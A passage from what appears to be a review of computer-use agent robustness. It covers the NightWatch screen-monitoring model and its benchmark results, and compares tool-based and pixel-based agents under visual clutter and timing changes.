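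Until someone runs this comparison, the best-supported advice is to improve the agent's general ability first. Clean training gave most of the benefit in *ENVS*, and only specific, severe disturbances, such as AgentHijack's pop-ups, seem worth targeted training.

### Changing when the agent looks

Training can't help an agent deal with a chat window that opens after its last screenshot. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this problem with NightWatch, which adds a small, fast model that monitors the screen continuously and leaves the agent's own model and instructions unchanged.

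An ordinary agent waits for a fixed time after each action before looking at the screen again. The scripts that come with OSWorld use waits from zero to ten seconds. After a short wait, the agent can see a page that is still loading, while a long wait wastes time and can make it miss a brief message.

NightWatch captures ten frames a second. A simple comparison of pixels detects when something has changed, and the small model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, then answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the page is still loading. It gives each answer a probability. Fixed rules use these probabilities to decide what happens next:

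| Moment | What triggers the rule | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is reasoning | At least 50% probability of a new dialog, an error or a different page | Cancels the reply and restarts from the current screen |
| The agent is about to act | At least 80% probability that the target has gone, changed or become covered, or that a new dialog has appeared | Discards the action and restarts |
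| The agent has just acted | No significant change for 0.3 seconds, at least 99% probability that the screen has settled, and less than 50% that it is loading | Takes the next screenshot |

If a chat window covers the Save button while the agent is reasoning, NightWatch can cancel the agent's reply and have it start again from a screenshot that includes the window. If the window appears just before the click, NightWatch can discard the click. To keep a busy page from blocking the agent forever, NightWatch allows at most two cancelled replies and two discarded actions per step, and never waits more than ten seconds after an action.

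Su and colleagues trained the small model on 344 recorded runs on newly written tasks and on 15,000 artificial examples. To teach it when a screen has settled, they labelled a moment in a recording as settled only if nothing changed during the next second, because a page can stand still briefly and then load more content.

The NightWatch experiments used two agents, one with the large model MiMo-V2.6-Flash and one with the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. The desktop test consisted of 100 OSWorld tasks, and the web test consisted of 49 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, in which pages change while the agent works. The agents attempted each task three times.

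| | MiMo, fixed waits | MiMo, NightWatch | Qwen, fixed waits | Qwen, NightWatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, OSWorld | 66.3% | 68.0% | 56.3% | 58.7% |
| Time outside reasoning, OSWorld | 197 s | 133 s | 190 s | 112 s |
| Total time, OSWorld | 666 s | 615 s | 702 s | 625 s |
| Success, DynaCU-Bench | 39.5% | 44.2% | 34.7% | 34.7% |

The time saving is the firmer result. NightWatch cut the time spent outside reasoning by 33% with MiMo and 41% with Qwen, both statistically significant reductions. Because reasoning takes up most of a run, total time fell by only 8% and 11%.

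The evidence that NightWatch raises success rates is weaker. On DynaCU-Bench, MiMo succeeded in seven more of 147 runs, and Qwen gained nothing. When the team ran the fixed wait again in their own software, MiMo scored 33.3% instead of 39.5%. This 6.2-point difference between two versions of the same baseline is larger than the 4.7 points MiMo gained with NightWatch.

The improvement also did not extend to every kind of change. With MiMo, success rose from 70.4% to 81.5% on live dashboards but fell from 36.7% to 33.3% on brief notifications. Restarting the agent doesn't make it reason faster. On the 21 tasks that MiMo failed in every run, with and without NightWatch, it reasoned for about nine seconds per step, and the information it needed often changed before it finished.

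Discarding outdated actions seems to work as intended. On DynaCU-Bench, the area around the target had changed by the time of the action in 15.9% of cases without this rule and 3.6% with it. In one game, a mole moved from the centre hole to another while MiMo was preparing its click. NightWatch discarded the click, and the agent hit the mole in its new place. On OSWorld, where the screen rarely changes, NightWatch discarded only about three actions per 100 tasks.

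PUSV, an earlier and simpler safeguard, checks the pixels around the target just before a click and cancels the click if they have changed too much. It lowered MiMo's success on DynaCU-Bench to 33.3%, mainly on dashboards and notifications, because it couldn't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that mattered. A watcher also has to be fast. With a 27-billion-parameter decision model that took 7.6 seconds per check, the agent's success was 32.7%.

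The watcher needs one graphics card, and the agent's own model cost at most 3% more to run than with fixed waits.

Neither test compares the same tasks with and without a stressor, so the results don't show how much NightWatch reduces the drop in performance caused by interruptions. Running it on OSWorld-Noisy would be a natural next step. NightWatch should help most when a window appears between the agent's screenshot and its action, and it offers little help when the desktop was already crowded before the agent began.

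### Relying less on pixels

Developers can also give the agent a text description of the interface, or tools that let it work without clicking. The options protect against different problems and have different requirements.

Accessibility trees and the DOM can spare an agent from working out screen coordinates, but support for accessibility trees varies between applications, and clutter on a web page also appears in the DOM. Command-line tools avoid windows and buttons, but the agent needs permission to run commands, and a wrong command can damage many files at once.

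Structured input alone does not guarantee robustness. In tests by Wu and colleagues, AppAgent had a list of screen elements but still lost 62.5% of the successes it had achieved without visual disturbances when these were added. The tool-based OpenManus lost only 6.2%. AppAgent's figure comes from only a few phone tasks, so the size of the gap is unreliable.

OpenManus also had the advantage of receiving no screenshots, so a blurred page or washed-out colours could not affect it. This advantage is little evidence of its ability to cope. Its loss over all kinds of disturbance was more than twice its visual loss, so it must have lost more to changes in timing, behaviour or meaning, which still affect an agent that reads text from tools.

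In *MacAgentBench* (July 2026), the same model completed 73.7% of the tasks with tools and recipes, but 39.2% with the screen alone. Some of that gain may come from the recipes, because guidance on how to do a task could help even an agent that has to click. A run with the recipes but without the tools would separate the two effects. Still, the 34.5-point gap is larger than any gain from the training methods above, so a developer who only wants to finish more tasks should probably try tools before retraining a model.

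### Why bypassing the screen is not robustness to it

An agent with tools may lose little performance under clutter because it rarely looks at the screen. Suppose it completes 80 of 100 tasks on a clean desktop, 50 with commands and 30 by clicking. If clutter halves its success at clicking, the total falls from 80 to 65. The relative drop is 19% overall, but 50% on tasks that depend on the screen.

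The lower figure is right for an employer whose work has the same mix of tasks and whose computers allow the same tools. It would be badly misleading for a program without scripting or accessibility support, where the agent has to do everything by clicking.

An agent that bypasses the screen can also miss information it needs. If a user has unsaved changes in an open spreadsheet and the agent edits the file with a script, one set of changes may overwrite the other. A window covering the Save button may also give the agent a reason to stop, such as a message from a colleague that the figures are wrong. An agent that presses the button through the accessibility interface will miss that message.

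A tester should run the agent twice under each stressor, once with all its usual tools and once with only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, and compare each run with a clean run that uses the same tools. The tester should also log which tasks the agent completed without using the screen.
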